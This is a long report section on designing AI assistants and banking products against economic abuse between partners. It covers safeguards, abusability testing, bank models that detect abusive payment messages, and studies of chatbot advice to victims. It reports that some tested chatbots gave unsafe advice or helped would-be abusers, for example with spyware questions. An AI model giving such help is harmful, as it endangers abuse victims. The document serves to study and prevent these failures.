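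### Payments, reports and memories that carry on

An assistant that does nothing when a couple separates can still favour one partner, because it keeps following instructions from before the separation. If Ben scheduled a transfer of £800 a month from the joint account to savings in his own name, leaving it running favours him. The assistant should pause the transfer but keep paying the rent and the electricity bill. It should not cancel a bill just because one partner asks, since the other may depend on what it pays for.

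The report on every purchase Ana makes over £20 is a simpler case. If she ever really agreed to it, she did so as part of a household budget that no longer exists. It should stop when she withdraws her consent, even if Ben objects and even though he owns the assistant's account. Stopping it could alert him, so she needs to be able to choose when that happens.

The assistant's memory holds information from both Ana and Ben. It should no longer use what one told it to answer the other. Deleting everything would be a mistake, because the log showing that Ben asked for £17,500 that evening may be evidence, and either of them may have to disclose financial records to a court. Each should be able to keep a copy of their own conversations and the joint account records, and neither should be able to erase the other's. Existing products do not reliably offer this.

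A shared login makes all of this harder because the assistant cannot tell who is typing. Ben could sign in and approve his own transfer as Ana, or ask what she has been saving for. While they share a login, the assistant should not treat an approval given through it as the other person's consent. It should also assume that Ben will read anything Ana asks, and should not mention her new address or her plans there. If Ben changes the password, Ana may be unable to get the joint account's records when her solicitor asks for them.

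## Safeguards for shared accounts and money features

Much of the trouble over Ana and Ben's £18,000 would be easier to handle if the assistant had been designed for two people who might later disagree. Researchers, charities and a few companies have proposed ways to design such products, mostly for banks and connected devices. Few of these proposals have been tested, so the evidence for them comes mainly from what survivors say and how abusers already behave.

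### Who recommends what

Catherine Fitzpatrick, a former Australian bank executive, has probably had the most direct influence on companies. Her "Designed to Disrupt" papers began with banking in 2022 and have since covered insurance, energy and water. The first, the Centre for Women's Economic Safety's *Designed to disrupt*, covers ways to redesign financial products to make it harder for abusive customers to harm others. In an article for The Conversation, Fitzpatrick recommends giving each holder of a joint account a separate password, login and portal to make separating later simpler and safer. Her main recommendation is an abuse clause, which lets a bank suspend or close the account of a customer who uses it for financial abuse.

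Thirteen Australian banks adopted abuse clauses within a year, according to Mondaq's *General insurance policies*. By May 2025, more than 50 Australian businesses in ten sectors had done so, according to Fitzpatrick's *Safety by design for essential services* (2025).

The effect of the clauses is less clear. Parliament of Australia's *Safety by design and industry wide options for reform* reports that six banks, four of them major, had ended about 37 services under their new terms. That is very few for banks with millions of customers, so they must either miss most abuse or hesitate to act on it. Fitzpatrick also found two banks reporting that over 90% of customers stopped sending abusive payment messages after a warning letter. This is encouraging, but a bank cannot see whether those customers switched to text messages. She acknowledges that an abuser may blame his partner for whatever the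 bank does.

In the first half of 2025, Clare Wiper of Northumbria University led a British project, with Kathryn Royal of Surviving Economic Abuse among the researchers, that brought together six survivors and six employees of five banks. Royal and colleagues report that the participants rewrote fictional stories of abuse to give the victim a better outcome, then designed changes to bank products. They checked their best ideas against six questions, including whether the victim gives continuing consent and whether an abuser could turn the idea against her.

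The survivors then voted, and their top two ideas were better protection for joint accounts and one that depends on recognising abuse. Wiper says in *Researchers call for UK banking industry to ‘design out’ economic abuse*, published by Today's Family Lawyer, that prevention can be as simple as asking one more question when a couple opens a joint account. But the project involved only 12 people, and one bank employee admitted holding back practical objections to avoid discouraging the survivors. Its ideas are therefore a better guide to what survivors want than to what banks can do.

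The other recommendations are more general. Since 2019, the Australian regulator eSafety has promoted Safety by Design, which asks companies to look for possible harms before they release a product and not to leave safety to the user. Burne James, Franklin and colleagues (2019), who worked for IBM, published checklists for software teams in *Coercive Control Resistant Design*. They say they are not specialists in domestic abuse. IBM's Policy Lab later proposed five design principles, which Nuttall's *Five Technology Design Principles to Combat Domestic Abuse* presents as a response to a global surge in domestic violence.

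The IBM guide notes that some people who are being abused do not yet know it, and so will never look for a setting labelled "domestic abuse". Several survivors in the British project said this had been true of them. Protection therefore works best when every customer has it from the start. Having it then does not reveal that someone is being abused.

### How abusability testing works

Abusability testing, as eSafety explains, adapts usability testing to measure how easily someone can misuse a product. The audit of 30 banking and payment apps by Bellini and colleagues provides a method that other testers could follow:

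1. Search existing research for the harms abusers cause with similar products.
2. Go through the product's normal screens as the abuser, and record what works.
3. Read the company's terms to see what they forbid and whom they hold responsible.
4. Turn the findings into short stories about realistic couples.
5. Show the stories to people who work with victims or run such products, and ask what the testers missed.

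Suppose a company is planning a shared spending summary for couples. Every Sunday, its assistant reads the joint account and each partner's own account, tells both partners what the household spent, and answers their questions. Nobody appears to have published an abusability test of such a feature, so the results here are hypothetical.

The testers start with the 16 harms that Bellini and colleagues list. A spending summary could most obviously help an abuser with monitoring, location tracking and false evidence. In a similar story from the audit, a student called Jonas secretly adds his thumbprint to his girlfriend's phone, has alerts about her accounts sent to his number, and tells her which kinds of spending are too high.

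Next, the testers act as three versions of Ben. The first owns the assistant's account, the second knows Ana's passcode, and the third has moved out but still gets the summary. The testers pay £90 to a solicitor from a test account in Ana's name. As Ben, they ask what was new this week and who spent the most, and they try to switch off Ana's copy. They then check whether anything on Ana's phone would have warned her.

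An assistant needs more testing than an ordinary app because its answers to the same request can vary. Testers should ask each question in several wordings and keep asking over a long conversation, since some models become more likely to reveal private information as a conversation goes on.

In the first round, the summary includes the solicitor's name. The company replaces the names of firms with totals for each type of spending, but "Legal services: £90" still reveals the legal spending. It then shows only one total for the household. A tester asks for the week's total on Tuesday and Wednesday, gets £212 and then £302, and works out that somebody spent £90 in between. If Ben knows he didn't spend it, he can infer that Ana did. Hiding details fails because the assistant still uses her payments to answer him. The company can solve this by leaving Ana's own account out of the summary unless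 she adds it. Ben can still see payments from the joint account, but he could already read those on the bank statement.

The testers then read the terms and find that Ana is responsible for anything anyone does with her login. Bellini and colleagues recommend removing that responsibility when the customer acted under coercion. Finally, survivors and support workers read the story of Ana and Ben. One might point out that Ben will ask why Ana's account is missing, which is a good reason to leave out everyone's own account by default. eSafety advises companies to design the remedies with survivors.

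A test like this shows what an abuser could do but doesn't measure how many will do it. It also can't reproduce fear, because the testers go back to being colleagues afterwards. Publishing the results also carries some risk. Most of the professionals in the app audit wanted the results made public, but one lawyer worried that the opposing side would ask why her client had used an app everyone knew was unsafe.

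### Separate logins and private space

Giving each partner a separate identity stops one from acting as the other, and most of the other safeguards depend on it. However, this arrangement is less convenient for ordinary couples. For example, if the partner who always deals with the gas company is in hospital, the other will need formal delegated access to take over.

An abuser will probably demand the password or add his own fingerprint to the phone. Apps can partly block the use of an added fingerprint by turning off fingerprint login whenever somebody adds a new print, as the banking apps in the audit did. Bellini and colleagues want banks to explain to the customer why fingerprint login was turned off.

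Private space by default means that each partner's own accounts, questions and plans stay hidden from the other until their owner shares them. NZ Herald reports that IBM's principles go further and would limit bank transaction data to individual users even when they share an account. That seems too strict for a joint account, because either partner may need to check whether the rent has gone out or a stranger has used the card. Privacy can also hide one partner's gambling debts from the other. Keeping individual accounts private and joint accounts open to both partners makes more sense.

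Contact details need protection even when transactions are shared. The Australian Treasury (2021) explained that customers in Australia's data-sharing scheme could share their own personal details but not those of another account holder, except under a power of attorney. This restriction did not cover the account's transactions.

An abuser who cannot see an account may insist that his partner open it in front of him. The British project proposed a "safe mode" for this situation, in which an ordinary login would show only what the customer had chosen to show. She could leave out a savings account, a balance or the places where she had shopped. Seeing everything would require a stronger login. This might work well until abusers hear about it, and then some will demand to see what is hidden. It would still help against a man who glances at her phone while she is in the shower.

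### Access lists and consent that expires

A visible access list shows every person, device and program that can see or control something, and ideally when each last did so. With such a list, the woman whose heating keeps turning off would have seen that her ex-husband still had access. The list has almost no downside for couples beyond the few minutes it takes to read.

It is hard to decide who should see which list. Burne James and colleagues want products to notify existing users when someone new gets access to a shared device or service. This would catch a man who secretly adds himself to the account. But if Ana signs in from a new phone at her sister's house, Ben would learn from the same alert that she has a new phone. The IBM guide recognises that notifying everyone conflicts with privacy, and suggests letting users decide. It would be better to show both partners who can control the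 accounts and devices they share, and to show only Ana who can access her own, so that Ben gets no alert if she lets a lawyer read her account.

Permissions also stay in place after the reasons for them have gone. In one of the IBM guide's fictional examples, Alex secretly buys clothes through an account he shares with his abusive partner, Lana. He has forgotten that the account notifies every user, so Lana finds out and restricts his money for a week. Burne James and colleagues recommend regularly reminding users who can see what. The British project similarly proposed that lenders speak to each joint mortgage applicant separately, then check with each holder once a year that they are still happy with the mortgage.

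Repeated questions annoy people, and many will press "yes" without reading. An abuser can also stand beside his partner while she answers. Permissions that expire unless she renews them are therefore safer, because she can let his access lapse without refusing him. He may tell her to switch it back on, but she can truthfully say that it ran out. Payments for rent and other regular bills should be exempt from expiry.

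### Approval by both, and delays

Requiring both partners to approve a large transfer stops either of them from emptying a joint account overnight. Under the British proposal, either partner could move up to a set share of the balance, such as half, without the other's approval, and both would have to agree to change the limit. The limit would need to apply to each person's total over a period. If it applied to each transfer, Ben could take half of the £18,000, then half of what was left, then half again, leaving £2,250.

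Joint approval also gives each partner a veto, which an abuser may value more than the money, and he can learn from each request what his partner is planning. It therefore has to come with a private allowance, like the one that would have paid Ana's deposit. For ordinary couples, joint approval can delay urgent payments, such as a boiler repair when one partner is on a plane.

Participants in the British project suggested allowing payments above a certain amount only when both account holders were in the same room. That would stop large secret transfers, but it would also make it easier for Ben to threaten Ana, and she couldn't approve these payments after moving out. Each of them should approve alone, on their own phone.

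A delay, which campaigners call "positive friction", gives people time to reverse a transaction they made under pressure or did not know about. Jasmine Opdam of Redfern Legal Centre asked the Australian inquiry what harm it would do to make borrowers wait an extra minute, or even five, for a loan. A bank replied, in effect, that customers expect speed, according to the Parliament of Australia. Opdam is right that most borrowers would hardly notice the wait, but five minutes does little for a woman whose partner is sitting next to her unless someone uses the time to speak to her alone. A one-day delay would help more but inconvenience more people.

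Banks now focus most of their checks on first payments, which is the wrong place to catch this kind of abuse. A bank employee in the British project explained that the first payment to somebody looks suspicious, and each later one looks more normal. That makes sense for fraud by strangers. But when a woman pays her partner increasing amounts each month, the bank asks fewer questions, even though the increase may be a sign of control.

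Designers also need to decide who can cancel a delayed action. If Ben can cancel Ana's transfer during the wait, the delay gives him another veto. Ana should be able to cancel her own payment, and Ben should be able to hold up only what exceeds her allowance. Delays suit actions that are hard to undo, such as removing a person from the account, deleting records or sending the savings abroad. An abuser may use the wait to pressure his partner to approve the action, so the product should not show him a countdown.

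### Logs that neither partner can erase

The IBM guide recommends that designers never let one user change "the 'truth' or history". It gives the fictional example of John, who agrees by message that Julie can spend the day with friends, deletes the messages while she is out, and then convinces her that she imagined the conversation. A log of who changed the heating or moved the savings would protect people against the same manipulation.

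A log of instructions to the assistant reduces privacy. Most couples would dislike a permanent record of every change to the thermostat, and a controlling partner would use it to monitor the other. The log should therefore cover shared money and settings, and leave out private questions and what each partner buys from their own account. It should also record which login gave each instruction. An abuser can still use his partner's phone to give instructions under her login, so the log's protection depends on how well the partners' logins are kept separate.

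### Safe ways to make contact

British banks already offer several safe ways to seek help. Which? reports that many banks take part in Safe Spaces, a scheme that lets people phone a support service from a branch. Lloyds has buttons that quickly close its pages on financial abuse, and the Co-operative Bank has an online form for reporting it. Royal and colleagues report that Barclays lets customers ask for a call at a safe time. Some banks also offer sort codes that do not reveal where a customer lives.

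These services place almost no burden on ordinary couples, but an abuser can check his partner's phone or go with her to the branch. Branches are also closing, at an average of 53 a month over the past decade. Post can be just as dangerous. Ribnick, writing for American bankers, reports a warning that paper statements may go to an address the abuser monitors. In one of the British project's fictional stories, a bank posts the closing statement for a joint account to both holders, and the man learns the woman's new address from it. Project participants proposed letting customers use the address of a friend or a bank branch.

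A financial planner in the app audit recommended a trusted contact, someone the bank can call if it suspects abuse. Banks offer this mostly to protect older customers. A lawyer in the same study objected that victims rarely have a contact who isn't also under the abuser's influence. For many married people the obvious choice is their spouse, so banks should let customers change the contact privately and tell them they don't have to choose their partner.

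Asking for help once is safer than asking repeatedly. According to UK Finance's *Financial Abuse Code*, 25 banks and building societies have agreed to accept a shared form for reporting that a customer has experienced economic abuse. A debt adviser can send the form to each of them, so the customer does not have to explain the abuse to each one herself.

### Leaving without permission

Under IBM's principles, as Cities Today describes them, each family member should be able to subscribe and unsubscribe individually, which is a limited form of unilateral exit. Origin's "Leave partnership" button already comes close to allowing this.

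Joint bank accounts are harder because they hold money. The British project proposed treating the two holders like "tenants in common", a form of home ownership in which each person has a distinct share. Either holder could then press a button to split the balance and send half to each person's own account. Ana would receive £9,000 without needing Ben's signature.

Splitting the money in half is simple and quick, but half may be the wrong amount. The money might be Ana's inheritance, or the rent might be due the next morning. The button also cannot divide an overdraft or a mortgage, which the lender can still collect from either of them. Ben could empty the account before Ana presses the button, so transfers also need a limit. The split also fails for someone whose partner has never let her have her own account, unless the bank can open one for her privately.

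Ben will also notice when Ana leaves the shared budget, however politely the app words the message. She should be able to download her records and set up a new account beforehand without triggering an alert, and then choose the day she leaves.

### How strong the evidence is

No published trial appears to have measured whether any of these safeguards reduces economic abuse. "In use" in the table means only that some product or bank offers the safeguard. Bellini and colleagues directly tested only the new-fingerprint check, and they tested whether it worked on a phone, not whether it protected victims.

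| Safeguard | What it prevents | Cost to ordinary couples | How an abuser might respond | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identities | One partner acting as the other | Two logins to manage | Demand the password | In use; new-fingerprint check tested |
| Private space by default | Monitoring of a partner's own money | Hidden debts are harder to spot | Insist on seeing everything | In use in Origin; safe mode proposed |
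| Visible access lists | Forgotten or secret access | A few minutes' reading | Look for new phones or helpers | In use in some products, missing from many |
| Consent that is renewed | Old permissions that never end | Repeated questions | Stand over the partner who answers | Proposed |
| Approval by both | One partner taking all the money | Large payments take longer | Refuse every request | In use on some joint accounts; limits by size proposed |
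| Logs neither can erase | Denial and deleted evidence | Less privacy | Read them, or act from the other's phone | Bank records in use; assistant logs proposed |
| Delay with reversal | Permanent loss under pressure | Urgent payments wait | Use the wait to threaten | Proposed |
| Safe contact channels | Discovery while seeking help | Almost none | Check the phone or post | In use |
| Unilateral exit | Needing an abuser's signature | Shared plans end suddenly | Take the money first | In use in Origin; splitting a joint account proposed |

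If a company can build only a few of these safeguards, separate identities and private space should come first. They help a person who has not yet recognised the abuse, and they work without the product having to determine which partner is telling the truth. Requiring both partners' approval is the riskiest safeguard to add alone, because it can trap the partner it was meant to protect unless each partner has an allowance to spend without approval.

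### What an assistant changes

Separate identities, access lists and safe contact channels can be used in AI assistants with little change. An assistant, like a bank's website, also needs to let users quickly exit content about abuse. The other safeguards need more work because an assistant can reveal information indirectly, retain information from sources a user has disconnected, and carry out many actions at once.

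Private space is the hardest to adapt. Suppose Ben knows that the joint account holds £18,000, and Ana has £2,000 in an account he doesn't know about. He asks the assistant whether they could pay £19,000 in cash for a car. If the assistant has read both accounts and says yes, it reveals that there is more money somewhere. Instructing it to keep Ana's savings secret would not reliably prevent this, so it should have no access to her account when it answers Ben.

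The assistant's wording can also reveal what one partner has. If it says "I can't discuss Ana's savings," Ben learns that she has some. Saying "I can see only the joint account" in every household avoids this, but happy couples then get less useful advice about a car or a mortgage until both partners choose to share.

When Ana withdraws Ben's access to her account, the assistant may still have last month's summary of it in memory. Withdrawing access should therefore also cut Ben off from anything the assistant learned from her data. Her consent should also be for a stated purpose, because she may want a warning before she goes overdrawn without wanting the assistant to answer Ben's questions about her. The assistant should send requests to renew a permission to her own phone, not the kitchen speaker.

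It is less clear whether Ana should be able to read what Ben has told the assistant about her. She has an obvious interest in correcting a claim that she is bad with money. But a right to search his conversations would also let an abusive partner search a victim's. The assistant should not reveal one partner's private conversations to the other, or repeat one partner's claims about the other as facts in advice to both.

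An assistant that can act for its users needs limits on the combined effect of its actions as well as on each one. If payments over £500 require both partners, Ben could ask it to move £6,000 in 12 transfers, and it might finish before Ana looked at her phone. The limit should apply to the total he moves each month, and the bank should enforce it so that he cannot avoid it by using another app. Removing a user or changing the address for statements should also count as a major action, though neither costs anything. The log should come from the system that carried out the instruction, because the assistant's own description of what it did could be wrong. For locks and heating, Burne James and colleagues recommend a manual control in the home, which would let Ana turn the heating back up whatever Ben had told the assistant.

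An assistant could also go too far in protecting someone. Fitzpatrick reports that women's safety experts fear automation will take decisions away from victims, and she calls consent "the critical factor". If Ana plans to leave Ben by Friday and removes him from one list on Tuesday, an assistant might also change her passwords and redirect her post. Ben would then find out that evening, before she had left. The assistant should offer her those steps privately and take them only if she asks.

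## Detecting abuse without making it worse

Software needs some sign that a victim may need help before it can offer it privately. Banks' experience of detecting abuse is mostly with the insults and threats that some abusers write in payment references, which software finds fairly well. It is much less likely to recognise a payment made out of fear. A wrong accusation or a badly timed warning can also leave a victim worse off than if nobody had noticed the abuse.

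### From banned words to a scoring model

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest retail bank, investigated abusive messages in payments in 2020 after customers phoned to complain. It found that more than 8,000 customers had received several small deposits with potentially abusive messages within three months, though some of the messages were jokes. Commonwealth Bank's *AI war against 'one cent' family violence perpetrators* (2026) describes a woman whose ex-partner sent her a few hundred tiny payments with threats attached after she had blocked his number and social media accounts and moved house. The payments cost him $2.38 in total.

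The bank first blocked payments that contained words on a list. *Detection of Abuse in Financial Transaction Descriptions Using Machine Learning* (Leontjeva, Richards and colleagues, 2023) describes how senders soon learned to write "u.n.b.l.o.c.k" instead of "unblock". A list also misses frightening messages that contain no rude words, such as one telling a woman how beautiful she looked at the station that morning in her purple jumper. In 2021 the bank therefore added a machine-learning model built by its own researchers.

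The model does not judge payments one at a time, because "I love you" could come from a husband or from a man she has told to stop. The difference becomes clearer if the message arrives every five minutes. Nor does it judge all of a customer's payments together, since an abuser may harass one person while paying many others normally. Instead, it scores each pair of sender and recipient over a month, in four steps:

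1. Language models rate each message for threats, insults, obscenity and emotions such as anger.
2. The system adds the pattern of payments, including how many the sender made in a day and for how much.
3. It measures any payments in the other direction in the same way, because people often avoid replying to an abuser.
4. A random forest, which combines the results of many simple decision trees, turns all this into a score.

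The researchers trained and tested the model on 1,039 pairs, of which domestic violence experts had labelled 283 highly abusive. The harmless pairs included friends chatting and people sending each other song lyrics, so that the model would not just learn to flag long messages. In tests, 68% of the pairs it flagged were abusive (precision), and it found 74% of the abusive pairs (recall). A version that used only the amounts and timing of payments, not message text, still reached 58% precision and 67% recall.

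These results do not show how the model would perform across all the bank's customers. More than a quarter of the test pairs were abusive, but in a real month fewer than five in a million are. The test figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 13% of harmless pairs. At that rate, for every million real pairs, it would flag about four abusive ones and 130,000 harmless ones. The true error rate must be far lower, because the researchers deliberately included harmless pairs that were hard to classify, but the bank still could not act on every flag.

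It therefore ranks the pairs, and staff review those with the highest scores. Of the top 50 in February 2022, 35 were highly abusive, including all of the top 25. Nobody checked the lower-ranked pairs by hand, so the researchers could not tell how many abusive pairs the model had missed that month.

### What staff do with a flag

Specialists in customer vulnerability read the messages and decide what to do. They may contact the recipient, send the sender a warning letter or arrange a welfare check. If the sender continues, the bank can close his account. Leontjeva and colleagues warn that acting and doing nothing can both be dangerous. They also point out that payment messages are harder to get rid of than social media posts. A victim who applies for a loan may have to show the lender bank statements that contain the threats.

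The bank has also planned a pilot in which it would report abusive messages to the New South Wales police only with the recipient's consent, according to iTnews' *CBA to pilot transaction abuse referrals to NSW police*. The recipient, who would have to live with the consequences of a report, therefore decides whether the bank makes one.

Commonwealth Bank blocked more than a million messages between 2020 and February 2026, by which time it was flagging about 3,600 high-risk transactions a year. iTnews' *CBA publishes anti-abuse AI and ML model* put the 2023 figure at about 1,500 high-risk cases a year. The two counts may use different units, and better detection could explain some of the rise.

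The number of blocked messages is a poor measure of serious abuse. In three months of 2021, the bank blocked 100,000 payments for offensive wording, while its AI model identified 229 senders of potentially serious abuse, according to Banking Day. A word filter blocks a lot of swearing between friends, and a determined sender can rephrase a blocked message.

Banks also have to decide whether to block the payment along with the abusive message. The New Daily (2021) reported that National Australia Bank blocked the message but let the payment through, because it feared that stopping the money would harm victims further. Westpac blocked both. Under Westpac's approach, a man could delay his children's maintenance by adding a swear word to the payment message, then blame the bank.

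### Britain and New Zealand

Since May 2026, customers of Nationwide, Britain's largest building society, have been able to hide the references on payments from particular senders and still receive the money. This helps a mother who cannot afford to block child maintenance. Starling Bank had already introduced a similar feature. By November, Nationwide's customers had hidden more than 38,000 references, according to Shaw, in *Thousands of payment references hidden since launch of feature to combat abuse*. That figure is a count of references rather than victims, and some senders may have been merely annoying. A woman who hides messages may also miss a threat she would have wanted to report.

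A British framework introduced in April 2025 lets the recipient's bank alert the sender's bank to abusive messages. It also covers one-penny payments with no message and threats spelled out in a series of single letters. Under its own process, Nationwide (2026) sends up to three warning letters and can then close the sender's account. It reports that the behaviour stopped after the first warning letter in every case, but doesn't give the number of cases. UK Finance's *From Control to Financial Freedom* (2024) noted that, at the time, a bank could close a basic account over the holder's conduct only if he had committed certain offences against its staff, so abusing another customer was not enough.

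Westpac New Zealand's word filter picked up thousands of messages a month in 2023, many of them jokes between friends or relatives. According to Scoop's *Westpac NZ Steps Up Efforts To Stop Abusive Payments*, only 115 had required action by late November that year, and the bank had not closed any accounts. Pravda.ru's *Westpac New Zealand reports 140 percent rise in domestic violence referrals* describes the bank's more recent use of AI to look for patterns of abusive payments. Staff can now put a hold on the sender's account. BNZ, another New Zealand bank, contacts recipients to ask what they need and can help them open a new account (BNZ, 2021).

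### Why forced consent is harder to detect

When someone sends an abusive message with a payment, the message is itself the abuse, and the bank has a copy of it and a record of who sent and received it. Experts can read these messages and agree on labels for training a model, and staff can ask the recipient whether she wanted the message.

When an abuser forces a partner to consent to a payment, the bank sees only a payment that looks authorised. Its records do not show whether the customer could have refused, which is the most important of the five questions for distinguishing shared finances from financial control.

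Reliable examples for training a model would also be hard to find. Many victims of forced payments never report them, so a bank that labelled only its confirmed cases as abuse would label the other victims' payments as harmless, and the model would learn to recognise victims who report abuse rather than victims in general.

Even asking the customer is less reliable for detecting forced payments than for detecting threats sent by bank transfer, because a woman making a forced payment may have her partner beside her when the bank calls. A woman who receives threats by bank transfer can probably answer alone, since the sender has often lost every other way to reach her.

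### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose, for illustration, that a company builds a detector for economic abuse between partners that catches 80% of abusive relationships and wrongly flags 10% of other couples. The number of correct flags would depend on how common the abuse is.

| Among 1,000 couples | If 15% involve abuse | If 2% involve abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Couples with abuse | 150 | 20 |
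| Correctly flagged | 120 | 16 |
| Missed | 30 | 4 |
| Other couples wrongly flagged | 85 | 98 |
| Total flags | 205 | 114 |
| Share of flags that are right | 59% | 14% |

If *p* is the share of couples with abuse, the share of flags that are right is 0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)). The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but the second has far more innocent couples for each abusive couple, so more of the flags are wrong. The 15% matches the British charity's survey of women, and the 2% is close to the official Australian rate for women. Because these estimates differ so much, a company could not know in advance whether most of its flags would be right.

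Among 1,000 couples, 20 of whom are affected, a detector could wrongly flag only about two of the other 980 if about nine in ten of its flags are to be right. If a detector wrongly flagged 10% of unaffected couples each month, and its mistakes fell at random, 72% of those couples would receive at least one false flag within a year. In practice, the mistakes would probably fall repeatedly on couples with unusual arrangements, such as one in which the wife holds her husband's bank card because he asked her to help him stop gambling.

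If each flag automatically froze a joint account, 98 innocent couples in the second column could lose access to their rent money. The freeze might not help the 16 victims, since it could cut off their money too. A flag on a couple also doesn't show which partner is the abuser. Even a letter offering help could be dangerous if the abuser opens it.

A flag could therefore justify a closer look by trained staff, but not an automatic freeze, accusation or warning. Human review works better for messages, where staff can read the threat, than for forced consent, where they would see the same ambiguous bank statement as the software. Banks can avoid that problem by offering help that every customer can find without being flagged, which also reaches people the detector misses. A bank should never treat the absence of a flag as evidence against someone who reports abuse.

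### How well AI systems advise victims

Some victims will ask an AI system for help. In the 2026 British survey of young women, 55% had learned about economic abuse from a digital source, a category that included AI chatbots, according to LBC. Two studies have tested the advice AI systems give about technology-facilitated abuse in general.

In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) selected 193 real questions from Reddit, Quora and earlier research. They put these to two general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and two chatbots for abuse victims, Ruth and Aimee. They told the general models that the user was a victim whose safety came first. Researchers then checked 268 answers to victims' questions against guidance from support organisations and official documentation.

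The researchers found that 86% of the answers were inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some way. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee. Answers were often unsafe because they left out a warning. In 80 instances, an answer failed to warn that making changes could lead the abuser to escalate. Some advice was useless. For example, 19 answers recommended securing the home Wi-Fi when the abuser lived in the house or had installed spyware.

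The researchers also asked 114 people who had experienced such abuse to rate some of the answers. Most felt at least somewhat confident about following them, and they rated the answers that experts considered perfect no higher than the flawed ones. Only 22 of the rated answers were perfect, so the test could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result suggests that victims cannot easily tell which advice is safe.

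In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with Google and Reddit. They collected 2,797 questions from a decade of posts on a Reddit forum about stalking. In September 2025 they put 50 of these to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two chatbots for victims, Ruth and HopeChat. Of the 250 answers, 49 (19.6%) contained advice that could increase the danger or destroy evidence, and only 42 covered everything essential.

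The rate of damaging guidance was 17.3% for the relevant webpages sampled and 13.3% for the relevant Reddit threads, but the samples differ too much to show that chatbots are worse. The general chatbots gave clearer instructions than the webpages, which made both their good and bad advice easier to follow. None of the sampled webpages on financial and payment platforms gave complete advice, and the chatbots' advice on these platforms was harder to act on than their advice on most other subjects.

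The drop from more than half unsafe in one study to about a fifth damaging in the other does not prove that AI systems have improved, because Prakash and colleagues counted missing warnings as unsafe, while Tabassum and colleagues looked for harmful recommendations. Companies have since replaced the general models in both studies with stronger ones, which may do better. Neither study tracked what happened to people who took the advice.

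### When correct advice is dangerous

Suppose a woman discovers that her partner can access her bank account from his phone, and she asks a chatbot how to stop him. The chatbot tells her to change her password, sign out every device and turn on alerts. These steps would work well against a stranger, but her partner is sitting next to her that evening when his app stops working. He now knows she has found out, and he may demand the new password or delete messages she could have used as evidence.

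To answer more safely, the assistant would first ask whether he can see the device she is using. It would then suggest steps he is unlikely to notice, such as saving a record of his access somewhere he can't reach and talking to a support worker from a friend's phone. She might open an account in her own name and have her wages paid into it, though he would notice if he expects to see them arrive. The assistant would explain how to remove his access, and what he will see when she does, only after covering these steps. Tabassum and colleagues recommend staging advice this way, starting with low-risk steps that the user can reverse.

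Waiting is also risky. If he is emptying the account tonight, she may have to act before she is ready, and the answer should help her compare the risks of waiting and of acting now. Some advice requires money she doesn't have. One survivor told Prakash and colleagues that getting her own phone plan would be difficult because her spouse paid the bills, and that asking for one could start an argument about why she wanted it.

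A single warning just before the risky step would probably be more useful than a page of general cautions. Survivors described many answers as overwhelming, including a 692-word answer from Ruth.

### Five ways to respond to a suspicious request

The request may also come from the other partner. Suppose Ben asks the assistant to lower the limit on Ana's card to £20 a day and to tell him whenever a payment fails. The assistant could respond in five ways.

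| Response | If Ana wants the limit | If Ben is controlling her |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | She gets what she wanted | The assistant enforces his rule |
| Ask about her consent | A short delay | Ben may lie, or pressure her to agree |
| Decline the part that affects her card | She has to set the limit herself | Ben may try another app |
| Offer private help | Almost no cost | It helps only if Ben cannot see it |
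| Alert someone | An upsetting intrusion | It may bring help or retaliation |

Complying is reasonable when a request affects only the person making it. Ben's request also affects Ana, who could find herself unable to pay at a supermarket till.

Asking Ben whether Ana agrees is nearly useless, because he already knows what he is doing. Questions do work on people who are being deceived. The Paypers' *Starling Bank launches AI Scam Intelligence agent* reports that an earlier Starling tool raised the rate at which customers cancelled suspicious marketplace payments by 300%. In Ben's case, the assistant has to ask Ana instead, and she needs to be able to answer alone.

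A New Zealand case shows what can happen when bank staff don't speak to a customer alone. An 84-year-old woman with limited English went to her bank with her son, who translated for her, and had him added to her accounts. She thought she was only letting him help. The bank's policy required staff to speak to her separately, but the Banking Ombudsman found no evidence that they had. When she later tried to move her money, her son objected and the bank put a hold on it. RNZ's *Mum awarded $10,000 after son blocks her access to money* (2026) reports that she might need to take legal action to regain control of it.

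The assistant can decline part of the request without accusing anyone. It could help Ben plan a budget and tell him that only the person who uses a card can change its limit. If every household gets the same answer, the answer doesn't reveal what the assistant suspects. If Ben and Ana both want the limit, it only takes a minute for Ana to set it on her own phone. The bank would have to apply the same rule, because otherwise Ben could change the limit in its app.

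Private help should not appear on Ana's phone just after Ben makes his request, because he may be holding the phone. A permanent help page is safer, and it is also there for Ben if he is the one being abused.

Alerting someone carries the greatest risk. A Spinoff article on New Zealand banks quotes a warning that stepping in could lead the sender of abusive messages to take "a different course of action". According to ANZ's *Using design to combat economic abuse* (2023), the bank reports some serious and imminent threats to the police. A request to lower a card limit is far less serious than such a threat. An assistant that called the police over these requests would send officers to many homes where there was no abuse, and might provoke the abusers in the others.

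The best default is therefore for the assistant to decline the part of the request that affects Ana unless she approves it privately. Help should always be available, and nobody should contact the police without her consent unless someone appears to be in immediate danger.

### When an abuser claims to be the victim

Ben could also write that Ana is abusing him financially, and ask for help getting into her account to collect evidence. He might be lying, or he might believe it. In the stalking forum's posts, Tabassum and colleagues found 242 questions that suggested abusive intent, about 8% of the questions about technology-facilitated abuse. They excluded these from their tests, but a public chatbot would receive them too.

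Prakash and colleagues did include such questions, including one asking for spyware that works on a recent iPhone. All four systems gave some answers that could help an abuser. Ruth and Aimee answered two thirds of these questions, although the researchers appear to have assessed those two on only six. The standard instructions for GPT-4o and Claude described the user as a victim, so the test partly shows what happens when an abuser claims to be one. Wording also changed some systems' answers in the audit of requests to justify abuse.

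An assistant also cannot rely on asking users whether their behaviour is abusive. In Bankwest's survey, almost one in three people did not consider it abusive to demand a partner's passwords.

It is safer for an assistant to judge a request by what the person wants to do than by whether their story seems true. It can help anyone open an account in their own name, save their own statements or find a lawyer, because these steps do little harm even if the person is lying. It should refuse to help anyone guess a partner's password, secretly read their messages or track their phone, however convincing the story. A real victim may want to do these things to prove the abuse, and a refusal will feel unfair. The assistant should explain other ways to get evidence, such as asking a lawyer to seek the partner's bank records through the court.

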